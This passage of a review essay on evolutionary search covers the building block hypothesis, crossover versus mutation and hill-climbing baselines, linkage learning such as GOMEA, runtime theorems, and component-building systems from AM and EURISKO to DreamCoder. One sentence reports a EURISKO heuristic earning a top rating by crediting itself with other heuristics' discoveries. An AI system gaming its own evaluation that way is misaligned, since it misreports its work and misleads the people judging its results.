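Fogel and Angeline ran a related test on systems of linear equations in *Assessing the Relevance of Processing Building Blocks*. They compared one-point and two-point crossover, which keep neighbouring values together, with uniform crossover, which chooses each value from either parent at random and so breaks up short blocks as much as possible. Uniform crossover found significantly better solutions. In small populations, crossing a parent with a randomly generated partner also did as well as or better than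 one-point and two-point crossover between two real parents. These results count against the idea that crossover works by protecting short blocks. They are weaker evidence against the broader idea that it works by combining good parts, because uniform crossover still combines values from two selected parents.

### Building blocks in evolved programs

Genetic programming, which John Koza did much to establish, usually represents a program as a tree. Its standard crossover picks a random subtree in each of two parents and swaps them. A subtree is a working piece of code, so it looks like a more natural building block than a stretch of bits. O'Reilly and Oppacher, in *The Troubling Aspects of a Building Block Hypothesis for Genetic Programming*, derived a schema theorem for such programs and found two reasons to doubt the hypothesis.

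First, a subtree's value depends heavily on the program around it. For the target x² + x + 1, with errors summed over 21 points, replacing the last x in the program x + 1 + x with x·x cuts the error from 11 to 0. Replacing the 1 in x + 1 with the same subtree raises the error from 7.7 to 21. Because crossover constantly moves subtrees to new places, a piece that raised fitness in one generation may lower it in the next. Bit strings have this problem too, although each bit keeps its position.

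The second concerns compactness. The subtree x·x has two internal links, and a cut at either one breaks it. Those are two of the four links in a five-node program, but two of the 100 links in a 101-node program. Because program sizes change more or less at random during a run, the protection that the schema theorem gives to short schemas becomes, in O'Reilly's words, "fortuitous rather than assured".

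Experiments with random partners gave similar results. In *Hill Climbing Beats Genetic Search on a Boolean Circuit Synthesis Problem*, Lang solved a task from Koza's book *Genetic Programming* more efficiently than genetic search by repeatedly crossing the best program so far with completely random ones. Lang suggested that, on this task, pieces of good programs may have no special value when moved into other programs. Koza (1995) replied in *A Response to the ML-95 Paper*, a 24-page document handed out at the conference.

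Angeline (1997), in *Subtree Crossover*, tested two forms of the headless chicken for program trees, on problems that included separating two interlocking spirals and predicting sunspot numbers. Both did at least as well as standard subtree crossover. Angeline concluded that subtree crossover is better understood as a macromutation that takes its new material only from the population. However, White and Poulding (2009), in *A Rigorous Evaluation of Crossover and Mutation in Genetic Programming*, note that Angeline's comparison covered only three problems and kept all the other settings fixed, so the ranking might change with a different population size or selection rule.

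Sean Luke and Lee Spector compared crossover with mutation on four problems in 1997, under varied settings. They later found flaws in their statistics and repeated the work with three times as much data. In *A Revised Comparison of Crossover and Mutation in Genetic Programming* (1998), they report that crossover has some advantage under the right settings, mainly in larger populations, but that the difference is surprisingly small. The two studies together amount to about 36,000 typical runs, and in many comparisons the difference was not statistically significant.

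The effect of population size fits Mitchell and colleagues' analysis, since a larger population can hold more distinct parts for crossover to join. Because population size matters, a comparison at one fixed setting can favour either method. To avoid this, White and Poulding tuned a crossover-only and a mutation-only system separately on each of six problems, then ran each tuned system 500 times with about 52,500 evaluations per run. Crossover was better by a meaningful margin on two problems and about level with mutation on the other four. Tuning the crossover system made a meaningful difference on three of the six, so the settings mattered at least as much as the choice of operator.

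### Hill climbing as a baseline

One of the two problems where crossover did better was the 11-multiplexer, a standard test in genetic programming. A program receives three address bits and eight data bits, and must output the data bit at that address. Its score is the number of correct answers over all 2,048 possible inputs. White and Poulding found that a crossover run beat a mutation run on this problem about 94% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

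Yet a hill climber had already beaten genetic programming on the same problem. Juels and Wattenberg's *Stochastic Hillclimbing as a Baseline Method for Evaluating Genetic Algorithms* tested a climber that started from a program with one node and repeatedly replaced a random node, keeping the result unless the score fell. Over 100 runs, it needed an average of 19,235 evaluations to find a correct program, compared with the 46,667 Koza had reported for genetic programming with crossover and no mutation. After 40,000 evaluations, 98% of the climber's runs had succeeded, compared with 28% of the runs in another of Koza's experiments.

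The two findings are compatible because "mutation" meant different things in the two studies. White and Poulding's tuned mutation replaced part of the program with a new random subtree nine levels deep, and they acknowledge that a more flexible kind might have done better. Juels and Wattenberg changed one node at a time. They also proved that, with these changes, no program for any Boolean task is a strict local optimum, so some single change always leaves the score at least as high. As on R1, accepting equal scores lets the climber keep moving. Crossover can therefore be the best operator in a comparison even though the method that uses it loses to a simpler one. The same could be true of later searches for neural architectures and of programs evolved by language models.

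A baseline can also show how to improve a genetic algorithm. Juels and Wattenberg tested hill climbing on job-shop scheduling, where each job is a fixed sequence of tasks on different machines and the aim is to finish all the jobs as soon as possible. On a standard problem with ten jobs and ten machines, where the best possible time is 930, their hill climber averaged 967 and a published genetic algorithm averaged 977, with 150,000 evaluations each. The climber used a different encoding, an ordered list of markers that each schedule the next task of one job.

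They then built a new genetic algorithm on that encoding, with a crossover operator that moves markers in one list to the positions they occupy in the other. The new algorithm averaged 956, compared with 966 for the climber in a fresh set of runs. On a problem with 20 jobs and five machines, it averaged 1,193, compared with 1,205 for the climber and 1,215 for the older genetic algorithm.

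## When recombination works: learned linkage and proofs, 1989 to 2026

The idealized genetic algorithm in the Royal Road analysis was fast because it started with information about which bits formed each block. Ordinary crossover lacks this information, so it may never combine the blocks in one string, even when the population contains all of them. From 1989 on, researchers built algorithms that identify the blocks during the search, and around 2000 others began to prove when crossover helps.

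### Traps and the mixing problem

A trap function rewards a block of bits for moving away from its best setting. *Parameterless Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithms* (Dushatskiy, Virgolin and colleagues, 2021) uses a version with five-bit blocks as a benchmark. A string's fitness is the sum of its blocks' scores, and each block scores as follows.

| Ones in the block | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
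|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

A climber that flips one bit at a time usually ends at 00000, and from there only a flip of all five bits raises the score. The schemas are also misleading, since blocks that match `0****` average 2, while those that match `1****` average 1.375. With four bits fixed, `0000*` averages 3.5 and `1111*` only 2.5. Researchers call such a problem deceptive. Part of the block 11111 doesn't help without the rest, so a child has to inherit all five bits together.

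Good blocks are easy to find, since one random five-bit block in 32 is already 11111, but they are hard to combine. Uniform crossover takes each bit from either parent with equal probability, so if one parent has 11111 and the other has 00000, the child inherits 11111 with probability (1/2)<sup>5</sup> = 1/32. If each parent has one good block where the other has 00000, a child gets both about once in 1,024 attempts. If each parent has two such blocks, a child gets all four about once in a million attempts.

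Meanwhile selection keeps copying the strings it already has, and blocks disappear from the population. Dirk Thierens and David Goldberg analysed this race between mixing and selection in 1993. If crossover is likely to destroy the blocks, the population needed to combine them in time may grow exponentially with the length of the string. *Scalability Problems of Simple Genetic Algorithms* describes the need for mixing as a boundary on the algorithm's settings. This boundary and the limit from the schema theorem enclose the region where the algorithm converges reliably.

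One-point crossover rarely splits a block whose bits are adjacent. But Sastry and Goldberg's model in *Scalability of Selectorecombinative Genetic Algorithms for Problems with Tight Linkage* suggests that mixing still determines the population size on moderate to large problems.

Hill climbers also benefit when the bits of a block are next to each other. Jones had tested a climber that randomises every bit between two random points. Watson points out in *Analysis of recombinative algorithms on a non-separable building-block problem* that this climber beats the genetic algorithm on traps of this kind, because it changes one block at a time. Both the climber and ordinary crossover fail if the bits of each block are scattered along the string. The algorithm then has to discover the linkage, which is the pattern of which bits depend on one another and must be inherited together.

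### Learning the linkage

Goldberg, Korb and Deb introduced an early attempt, the messy genetic algorithm, in *Messy Genetic Algorithms* in 1989. Each bit is labeled with its position in the solution, so the bits of a block can be adjacent in the string even if their positions are far apart. A string may omit some positions or specify others twice. The algorithm tests short blocks and then joins the good ones into longer strings. *An investigation of messy genetic algorithms* reports results on a 30-bit problem made of deceptive three-bit blocks. According to Dushatskiy and colleagues, later versions avoided exponential growth, but reordering the bits still took a lot of computation and had little statistical basis.

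When selection favours strings with certain blocks, the bits of those blocks tend to occur together, and later methods measure this in the population. The hierarchical Bayesian optimization algorithm fits a network of probabilities to the better strings and samples new strings from it. It solves traps in a polynomial number of evaluations, which is not achieved with models limited to pairs of bits. Fitting the network takes on the order of nℓ<sup>3</sup> steps per generation for n strings of ℓ bits.

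GOMEA, the gene-pool optimal mixing evolutionary algorithm, reduces that to nℓ<sup>2</sup>. It copies blocks that are already in the population, so it only has to identify which positions to copy together and doesn't estimate how probable each block is. Suppose a six-bit string has three blocks, at positions 1 and 4, 2 and 5, and 3 and 6. Each block scores 2 for two ones, 1 for two zeros and 0 for a mixture. After some selection, the population might be 011011, 101101, 110110 and 000000, with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 3.

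The algorithm first computes the mutual information of every pair of positions,

$$MI(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y),$$

where H is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a value is. Positions 1 and 4 always agree here. Each has an entropy of 1 bit and so does the pair, which makes their mutual information 1. Positions 1 and 2 show all four combinations equally often, so the pair has an entropy of 2 and the mutual information is 0.

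Next, the algorithm builds a linkage tree by starting with single positions and repeatedly merging the two groups with the highest average mutual information. This produces {1,4}, {2,5} and {3,6} before any larger group. If the members of two groups predict each other perfectly, as positions 1 and 4 do, one version of GOMEA keeps only the merged group.

The algorithm then mixes the strings. For each string and each group in the tree, it copies the values at the group's positions from a randomly chosen donor, scores the result, and undoes the copy if the score has fallen. For example, copying positions 1 and 4 from 101101 into 011011 gives 111111, the best string. Uniform crossover of these two parents produces that string once in 16 attempts on average, and one-point crossover can't produce it.

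This also deals with hitchhiking, since a good block is copied without any other bits. However, almost every copy requires an evaluation. A tree over ℓ positions has up to 2ℓ − 2 usable groups, so one generation can take hundreds of evaluations per string, while a standard genetic algorithm needs one.

However, the groups must be right. *Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm (GOMEA)* (Qiao, 2024) gives an example with three-bit traps in which the algorithm wrongly treats the first two blocks as one group. The string 111 011 011 scores 3. Copying six zeros into that group raises the score to 4, so the algorithm accepts the change and loses its one good block.

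### How well it scales

Dushatskiy and colleagues' best version of GOMEA took a median of 116,000 evaluations to find the optimum on 128 five-bit traps, a total of 640 bits. Ordinary mutation, flipping each bit with probability 1/640, would need about 290 trillion evaluations to correct a single trapped block. Anyone who knew the blocks could finish within 4,096 evaluations by testing all 32 settings of each one in turn, a shortcut Watson describes for any problem whose blocks are independent. So even a very good learner needs far more evaluations when it doesn't know the linkage at the start.

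The figure of 116,000 excludes the work of choosing a population size, which the researchers tuned until 50 runs in a row succeeded. But a version that automatically enlarges its population solved traps of twice the total length, 1,280 bits, in 171,000 evaluations.

GOMEA did much worse on a six-bit trap with two best settings, all zeros and all ones, each worth 6. The 20 settings with exactly three ones are local optima worth 5. If all 22 peaks were equally common in the population, one bit would carry only about 0.006 bits of information about another bit in its block, so the strong dependence within the block hardly shows in pairs. At 636 bits, GOMEA needed 11.4 million evaluations, against 360,000 for DSMGA-II, a rival algorithm that also learns linkage. Dushatskiy and colleagues attribute GOMEA's poor performance to the pairwise statistics, because it scales very well on this problem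 when given the correct groups.

Qiao analysed that easier case, where the correct groups are supplied, for ordinary traps. With m traps of k bits, GOMEA needs on the order of m<sup>3</sup>2<sup>k</sup> evaluations with high probability, if m grows faster than k and the initial population is large enough to contain every good block. The derivation replaces the random spread of good blocks with a smooth growth curve, so it is not quite a full proof.

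Qiao's experiment is more telling. A genetic algorithm with uniform crossover searched for the best combination of six four-bit traps, starting from a population that almost certainly held all six good blocks. Even with a rule to preserve diversity and ten times GOMEA's budget, it succeeded only about half the time.

### Blocks at every level

Traps and Royal Roads are separable, meaning the best setting of one block doesn't depend on the others. A search can therefore solve the blocks one by one without keeping alternatives. Watson and colleagues designed a problem without this property, hierarchical if-and-only-if (H-IFF). It splits a string into halves, quarters and so on down to single bits, and each piece whose bits are all the same scores points equal to its length.

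The string 11110000 scores 8 points for its single bits, 8 for its pairs and 8 for its halves, but nothing for the whole, for a total of 24. The two best strings, all ones and all zeros, score 32. Flipping any one bit of 11110000 lowers the score (11111000 scores 18), and reaching either optimum takes four simultaneous flips. For a search that flips one bit at a time, a problem of N bits has 2<sup>N/2</sup> local optima of this kind, or about 4.3 billion at 64 bits. But if the population also contains 00001111, crossover at the midpoint can produce 11111111. Before the halves are combined, 1111 and 0000 score equally, so the search must keep both versions of each block.

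Watson proved that recombination can solve H-IFF quickly. The proof uses an algorithm with two strings, each the complement of the other. Some cut point always lets one-point crossover between them raise the score, and the expected time to an optimum is at most ½N(log<sub>2</sub>N)<sup>2</sup> evaluations for N above 20. All 30 runs succeeded at every length tested, up to 4,096 bits.

The proof shows less about populations than it seems to. A string's complement adds no information, so crossing the two is the same as inverting one end of a single string. Watson concedes that one could call the method a hill climber. As with Belding's potholes, a hill climber with the right built-in move solves the problem.

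Watson therefore changed the second optimum from all zeros to 010101…, so that the complement of a good block is usually not a good block. The two-string method then fails, and the algorithm needs a larger population. Watson gives only an estimate for this case, without a proof. The estimate assumes that all strings finish one level before starting the next and that both versions of each block stay equally common. In the experiments, each child competed only against the parent it most resembled, which preserves diversity, and the results were below the estimate. But the required population roughly quadrupled each time the string length doubled, reaching 4,096 strings at 256 bits.

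GOMEA, with a tuned population, solved the original H-IFF at 1,024 bits in 92,000 evaluations.

### Theorems about diversity

In 2002, Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener published the first proof that crossover can speed up a genetic algorithm. In their problem, Jump<sub>k</sub>, a bit string's score rises with its number of ones until only k zeros remain. The score then drops sharply and recovers only at the string of all ones. With 100 bits and k = 4, strings with 96 ones score 100, those with 97 to 99 ones score between 3 and 1, and the optimum scores 104.

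A population soon gathers on the plateau of strings with exactly k zeros. Mutation alone then has to flip all k zeros at once, which takes on the order of n<sup>k</sup> evaluations. If two parents have their zeros in entirely different places, they differ in 2k positions, and uniform crossover picks the 1 in all of them with probability 4<sup>−k</sup>, or one in 256 for k = 4. Crossover can't remove a zero that both parents share.

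Crossover's success therefore depends on whether the strings on the plateau stay different from one another. Jansen and Wegener could guarantee this only if crossover was very rare, with a probability p<sub>c</sub> of order 1/(kn) or less, so that mutation had time to diversify the population. For 100 bits and k = 4, that means roughly one crossover in 400 steps, whereas Mitchell's example used a rate of 0.7. *How Population Diversity Influences the Efficiency of Crossover* (2024) recounts that for two decades, comparably strong results needed either such rare crossover or an added mechanism to maintain diversity.

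Opris, Lengler and Sudholt came closer to realistic settings in *A Tight O(4<sup>k</sup>/p<sub>c</sub>) Runtime Bound for a (μ+1) GA on Jump<sub>k</sub>* (2024). In their variant, each crossover produces several children from the same parents, and only the best one competes for a place in the population. They prove that diversity then settles near its maximum, so a constant fraction of crossovers involve parents with no zeros in common. In *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms* (Opris and Antipov, 2026), the algorithm instead tends to choose the two most distant strings as parents.

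| Algorithm on Jump<sub>k</sub> | Order of the expected time | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation only | n<sup>k</sup> | One string, standard mutation |
| Jansen and Wegener | polynomial in n, plus 4<sup>k</sup>/p<sub>c</sub> | p<sub>c</sub> of order 1/(kn) or less; k at most of order log n |
| Standard algorithm, constant p<sub>c</sub> | n<sup>k−1</sup> | Well-chosen population size and mutation rate |
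| Opris and colleagues | μn⌈λp<sub>c</sub>⌉ log k + 4<sup>k</sup>/p<sub>c</sub> | λ children per crossover; p<sub>c</sub> at most of order 1/k; population μ at least of order kn |
| Opris and Antipov | k4<sup>k</sup>n log n | Most distant pair chosen often enough; suitable population size |

For 1,000 bits and k = 4, ignoring constant factors, Opris and Antipov's bound is around ten million evaluations, compared with a billion for the standard algorithm at a constant crossover rate and a trillion for mutation alone. The billion is only an upper bound, and experiments suggest that the standard algorithm runs much faster.

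In Opris and Antipov's proof, crossover also helps build diversity, whereas earlier analyses assumed that mutation creates diversity and crossover merely uses it or even destroys it. Mutation occasionally produces a pair of strings further apart than any before, and crossover between the two makes more pairs at that distance. The population is then unlikely to lose the gain before the next mutation extends it. This works only if distant strings are often chosen as parents together. Neither choosing parents uniformly at random nor choosing them by fitness satisfies the theorem's condition.

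### Crossover when every bit is a block

Jump functions are built to need crossover. In *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms*, Sudholt (2014) proved that crossover also helps with counting ones, a problem known as OneMax. Any algorithm that uses only standard mutation, which flips each bit independently, needs at least about e · n ln n evaluations. Adding uniform crossover reduces this to about (e/2) · n ln n or fewer.

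The gain comes from mutations that leave the score unchanged. Suppose a mutation turns 11111100 into 01111110, gaining a one in the seventh place and losing one in the first. Both strings score 6. If the population keeps both, a quarter of their children by uniform crossover will be 11111110, which scores 7. The theorem therefore requires the algorithm to break ties in favour of strings with fewer duplicates. It also requires moderate population sizes and a selection rule that never favours a worse string over a better one. Sudholt found similar speed-ups on Royal Road functions, but in experiments rather than by proof.

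This comparison doesn't cover the climber from the Royal Road tests, which always flips exactly one bit. On OneMax the climber needs about n ln n evaluations, fewer than both Sudholt's bound of (e/2) · n ln n and the 1.19 · n ln n he gets by tuning the mutation rate. The theorem shows that crossover improves a standard evolutionary algorithm, but simple hill climbing is still faster. Benjamin Doerr, Carola Doerr and Franziska Ebel later designed an algorithm that needs fewer evaluations than the climber on long enough strings. It mutates one parent heavily, then crosses the best mutant with that parent to undo harmful changes, and needs at most on the order of n√(log n) evaluations. Any method that alters single strings, without favouring particular positions or bit values, needs at least on the order of n log n.

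The selection rule can also cancel the benefit. Pietro Oliveto and Carsten Witt proved that the simple genetic algorithm, with roulette-wheel selection and uniform crossover, needs exponential time on OneMax if its population is smaller than about the fourth root of the string length n. The strings' scores are so similar that roulette-wheel selection picks the better ones only slightly more often than the others.

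### Whether real problems qualify

The building block hypothesis thus holds on problems that break into parts, whether independent or nested, if crossover moves those parts intact and the population keeps different versions of them long enough to combine them. With linkage learning, no one has to place related bits side by side. It doesn't create parts where there are none, and the six-bit trap shows that real parts can be barely detectable with the usual statistics.

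Burjorjee objected that the building block hypothesis assumes too much about problems. The same objection applies to the newer algorithms, because their designers kept most of those assumptions. Textbooks advised users to choose an encoding with many building blocks, which Burjorjee compared to advising investors to buy low and sell high.

Dushatskiy and colleagues, however, report that clinicians use a member of the GOMEA family to plan brachytherapy, a treatment that places radiation sources inside the body, and that another version reconstructs the doses patients received in past radiotherapy. These successes suggest that some real problems have structure the method can exploit, although a good treatment plan doesn't by itself show how much the learned linkage contributed. The researchers also say that practical problems may differ greatly from their benchmarks, and they only hypothesize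 that good average results on the benchmarks will carry over.

Recombination may also help with engineering trade-offs. In *Pareto Optimality, GA-easiness and Deception*, Louis and Rawlins built a problem in which one half of the string serves one goal, the other half serves a competing goal, and the best design combines the two specialized halves. On 40-bit strings with a fairly broad peak around the optimum, a population without crossover never found the optimum in 11 runs, while two-point crossover found it in 64% of runs. A third method combined crossover with a selection rule that kept a design unless another was at least as good on both goals and better on one. It found the optimum in every run, and was the only method that succeeded when the peak was narrower.

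Louis and Rawlins suggest that many design problems are like this. They mention a beam that should have a high moment of inertia, which makes it stiff, and a small perimeter. But a smaller perimeter usually lowers the moment of inertia. Crossing the stiffest beam with the one with the smallest perimeter may produce only a compromise, because no beam is best at both.

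## Programs that build their own components, 1976 to 2026

The linkage-learning algorithms find which bits belong together, but their designers still choose the bits. A search could also store a good part, like "square" in the earlier example, as a new primitive that every later candidate can use.

The main difficulty is deciding which components to store. When a search finds a component, there is no way to tell which later solutions will need it, so the component has to be useful before the search reaches its final goal. Since 1976, researchers have provided that early benefit in very different ways.

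### AM and EURISKO

Douglas Lenat's program AM explored elementary mathematics without a fixed problem to solve. It started with about a hundred incomplete concepts from set theory, such as union, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, which proposed tasks and judged the results. Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* reports that within an hour AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. It also arrived at the statement that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. If the heuristics rated a new concept interesting, AM could use it in further changes, so the early reward for a concept came from Lenat's own taste, which he had written into the rules.

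Each concept's definition was a short piece of code, in the programming language Lisp, that tested whether something was an example of the concept. The code for "set of sets" checked that an object was a set and that all its elements were sets. To generalize the concept, AM could replace "set" with "list" in the code, assume that the result defined a concept, and search for examples.

In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) concluded that AM had really been searching among short Lisp programs. Lisp draws heavily on mathematics, so common mathematical ideas have short definitions in it, and a small edit to one definition often produces another useful one. Seen this way, Lenat wrote, it looks "much more like a fluke that AM worked". AM is a clear example of Altenberg's condition that a variation operator must embody knowledge of the problem, whether or not anyone put it there on purpose. AM also started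 with the concept of a bag, a collection that can contain repeats. Bags are the natural way to represent the inputs of arithmetic, so Lenat attached little significance to AM's discovery of it.

The same explanation applies to AM's decline. As AM built new concepts from earlier ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same edits seldom produced anything useful. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1984) asked where the meaning in such discoveries resides, and gave the choice of representation a crucial role.

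Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued that researchers in artificial intelligence build impressive programs without clearly stating the theory in them, and used AM as an example. They found its techniques somewhat obscure. Lenat agreed with the general point and conceded that the 243 rules in the thesis on AM corresponded to about 150 in the program, some very large. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, said that AM's behaviour was a success but its methodology was a failure, because nobody followed up by studying why it succeeded and where it failed. Running the same heuristics on definitions written in a less mathematical language would have directly tested whether AM's success depended on Lisp.

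Lenat's next program, EURISKO, treated heuristics as one more kind of concept to modify. Since heuristics propose and judge changes, this was an early attempt to improve the improver. Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, often more than a page of code, and at first AM's style of editing almost always ruined them. Over six years Lenat split the code into dozens of specialised slots, and the average piece shrank from 60 lines to three. The edits then began to produce useful heuristics. EURISKO also proposed new kinds of slot, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

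In one case, EURISKO applied a rule for generalizing any heuristic that had often succeeded. It replaced an AND in such a heuristic's condition with an OR. The new version applied much more often but was never useful more often, so EURISKO deleted it. It then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against ever replacing AND with OR in a condition. After testing them and recording the results, it kept that one and a variant of another.

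EURISKO's results in mathematics were modest. After about 500 hours, it had evaluated a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting. These included 11 valuable heuristics and seven new kinds of slot, but no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

EURISKO did better at designing fleets for Traveller, a science-fiction war game with more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand, and EURISKO ran simulated battles, compared winners with losers, and turned the differences into design rules. Its fleet of 96 mostly slow, heavily armoured ships won the national tournament in 1981. One of EURISKO's design rules was that the best value for almost any design choice is nearly, but not quite, extreme. The organisers then changed the game's rules, which made many of the old designs useless, but the "nearly extreme" rule was still useful. EURISKO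 used it to design a ship with practically no defences, which had a key role in the fleet that won in 1982.

EURISKO also learned something like linkage. In a simulation of evolving animals, it identified which traits had changed together in improved offspring and made later mutations more likely to change those traits together. One animal gained thicker and whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears in a single generation. Lenat reports that progress was rapid with these heuristics and almost nonexistent with random mutation, but gives no figures.

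It is hard to tell how much of this EURISKO did alone. During the 1,300 hours of computing on the fleets, Lenat reviewed the results about every 12 hours, removed heuristics that seemed invalid and rewarded the ones he liked. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO. Luo and colleagues don't count a gain as recursive if a person edits the improver between rounds. EURISKO's changes to its own control code always caused bugs, and one heuristic got a top rating by listing itself as a discoverer of what other heuristics had found.

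### Functions that evolve inside a program

Koza gave genetic programming a way to make its own subroutines, called automatically defined functions, and tested them at length in the book *Genetic Programming II* (1994). Each candidate program has a main branch and one or more branches that define functions the main branch can call. All the branches evolve together. In the basic version, the user decides how many functions to include and how many inputs each one takes.

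One test was even parity, where a program must report whether an even number of its inputs are 1, using only simple logical operations. Koza measured effort as the number of programs a search must process for a 99% chance of success. The functions reduced this number from 96,000 to 64,000 with three inputs, and from about 6.5 million to 464,000 with five, a factor of 14. A parity program can use a function that compares two bits repeatedly, so the function saves more effort as the number of inputs grows. On sufficiently easy problems, the functions increased the effort.

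Selection acts on whole programs, so a function survives only if the program containing it scores well now. Crossover can copy the function into other programs in the population, but no library stores it for the next problem when the run ends.

Lee Spector's Pushpop system, described in 2001, extended the idea to the variation operator. Programs in Pushpop must construct their own children, so the code that makes changes evolves along with the code that solves the problem. However, selection can favor a better way of making children only after the children are tested. Early systems of this kind solved only simple problems, and ordinary genetic programming with hand-designed operators remained more dependable.

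### Circuits made from circuits

*The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004; journal version 2006) describes a search that stores parts outside the candidates that first used them. The search starts with one primitive, the NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. People supply a list of needs, which are useful logical functions ranging from negation to adding two 8-bit numbers.

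At each step the program picks between two and 12 components at random, wires them into a circuit and compares the results with the list of needs. If the circuit comes closer to meeting a need than any existing circuit, or does the same job more efficiently, the program stores it as a new component. An improved circuit also replaces the old version in every larger circuit that uses it.

When its list of needs included only those relevant to addition, the search built an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. There are more than 10<sup>177,554</sup> possible functions with the adder's 16 inputs and nine outputs, so random wiring had no realistic chance of finding it directly. An 8-bit adder made only of NAND gates takes about 70 of them. But once the search has a full adder, which adds three single bits, it can lengthen any adder by one bit with one more component. In one run it made a 4-bit adder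 from a 3-bit adder and a full adder, and also attached a second 3-bit adder that did nothing.

Arthur and Polak then removed the full adder from the list of needs but kept negation, several other simple functions and adders of every size from one to eight bits. In a million steps, the search didn't find even a 2-bit adder.

When the full adder was back on the list of needs, the program occasionally built the 2-bit adder first, because circuits it had stored as progress towards a full adder were also useful for the 2-bit adder. In another case, the program kept a circuit that got the two high-order bits of a 2-bit sum right and the lowest bit wrong, and a later step added the parts that corrected it. A component therefore has to be the best so far at meeting a need on the list, even if it meets none exactly.

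In the Royal Road experiments, by contrast, the genetic algorithm was faster without bonuses for partial combinations, because a rewarded combination spread as a whole string and crowded out other blocks. Arthur and Polak's program avoids this by storing each part once, on its own, so the other parts remain available.

The list of needs contains a good deal of human knowledge. The search did worse when Arthur and Polak replaced the intermediate needs with random functions of the same size. It also often failed to reach complicated random functions from the standard intermediate needs. The method works best when the larger needs repeat the smaller ones, as adders do. The choice of list also affects speed, and some runs with the broader, general-purpose list took more than 675,000 steps to find a 4-bit adder. Arthur and Polak compare their result to one from Avida, a simulated world of self-copying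 programs, where complex functions evolved only if simpler ones also earned rewards.

### Modules without a library

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found in 2005 that changing the goal during evolution can make separate parts evolve without a store for them. They evolved circuits of NAND gates with four inputs. One goal was to output whether the first two inputs differ *and* the last two differ. The other replaced "and" with "or", and the goals alternated every 20 generations.

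Circuits evolved toward a fixed goal were usually tangled. When the goals alternated, the circuits evolved one part for each comparison and another that combined the answers. After a switch, only the combining part had to change, so a modular circuit recovered faster than a tangled one, which needed many changes. Goals that changed at random, with no shared sub-problems, did not lead to modular circuits.

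In 2013, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson evolved neural networks with a fixed goal, which was to recognise patterns in the left and right halves of a small image and combine the two answers. Selecting for accuracy alone produced mostly non-modular networks. When they also selected for fewer connections, the networks were more modular, scored higher and adapted faster to new tasks.

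In both experiments the modules brought an immediate benefit, either quick recovery at the next switch or less wiring. Neither search turned a module into a named component that other candidates could call, so these results explain how separable parts can arise but not how a search would collect them.

### DreamCoder

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) built *DreamCoder*, which selects components to store by how much they shorten the programs it has already found. People supply basic operations and a set of tasks, most of them specified by a few input-output examples. The system then cycles through three phases.

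In its wake phase, DreamCoder searches for programs that solve a set of tasks. In the first of two sleep phases, called abstraction, it looks for code that the solutions have in common and adds it to a library. In the second, called dreaming, it trains a neural network to predict which library functions a task will need. The training examples include solutions from the wake phase and random programs made from the library.

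Suppose the primitives are addition, multiplication and the number 1, and the wake phase has found programs for x² + 1, (x + 1)² and x⁴. DreamCoder measures a program's length by its probability in the current language, but counting symbols is enough to show how abstraction works.

| Code | Starting language | Symbols | With "square" | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + 1 | + × x x 1 | 5 | + square x 1 | 4 |
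| (x + 1)² | × + x 1 + x 1 | 7 | square + x 1 | 4 |
| x⁴ | × × x x × x x | 7 | square square x | 3 |
| Definition of "square" | none | 0 | × y y | 3 |
| Total | | 19 | | 14 |

The library entry for "square" adds three symbols but shortens the solutions by eight in total, so the system keeps it. If the system had solved only x² + 1, adding "square" would have raised the total from five symbols to seven, and the system would have rejected it, even if it might have been useful later.

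The second program doesn't contain the fragment x·x, so the shared pattern appears only after rewriting. DreamCoder searches every way of rewriting a program within three steps. When it discovered "map", a standard operation that applies a function to every item in a list, there were about 10<sup>14</sup> possible rewritings. A compact data structure let it represent them all in minutes.

Ellis and colleagues estimate search difficulty as roughly the number of choices at each point raised to the power of the program's length. With ten choices, there are ten million possible seven-symbol programs. If adding "square" as an eleventh choice shortens the program to four symbols, there are only 14,641 candidates. The neural network then reduces the number of likely choices. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) reports that the functions learned in drawing tasks included one that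 draws a polygon with any number of sides.

DreamCoder worked through 109 tasks on lists of numbers and built a library of around 20 operations. After six cycles it could sort a list with five function calls, in effect by taking the largest number, then the second largest and so on. It found that program in under ten minutes. The same program has 32 function calls when written in the original primitives, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10<sup>72</sup> years to find it. This is strong evidence of accumulation, although the comparison is with an estimate for blind search. DreamCoder's neural network also improves the search over time. But people choose the tasks, and the library grows only if their solutions share code.

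### Do language models reuse what they store?

Language models made libraries easy to generate, since one can ask a model for reusable functions. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked whether two such systems for mathematics used what they had stored. LEGO-Prover turns ordinary proofs into formal ones that the program Isabelle can check, and builds a library of lemmas, or small proved results. TroVE writes Python programs to answer mathematics questions and stores helper functions.

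LEGO-Prover learned more than 20,000 lemmas. Only 1,233 of them were among the inputs to its successful final attempts, and one appeared word for word in two solutions. Across 3,201 questions, TroVE ended up with 15 functions of its own and reused two of them, in a total of three correct answers.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then disabled reuse. On 12 problems, LEGO-Prover solved only one fewer problem when each had its own library. TroVE did better without its library on three of the four subjects tested, and the difference was statistically significant on two. The researchers attribute most of the systems' gains to repeated attempts and self-correction. The LEGO-Prover test was small, and the question set used for TroVE may offer little to reuse, because standard Python libraries already cover the parts its questions share.

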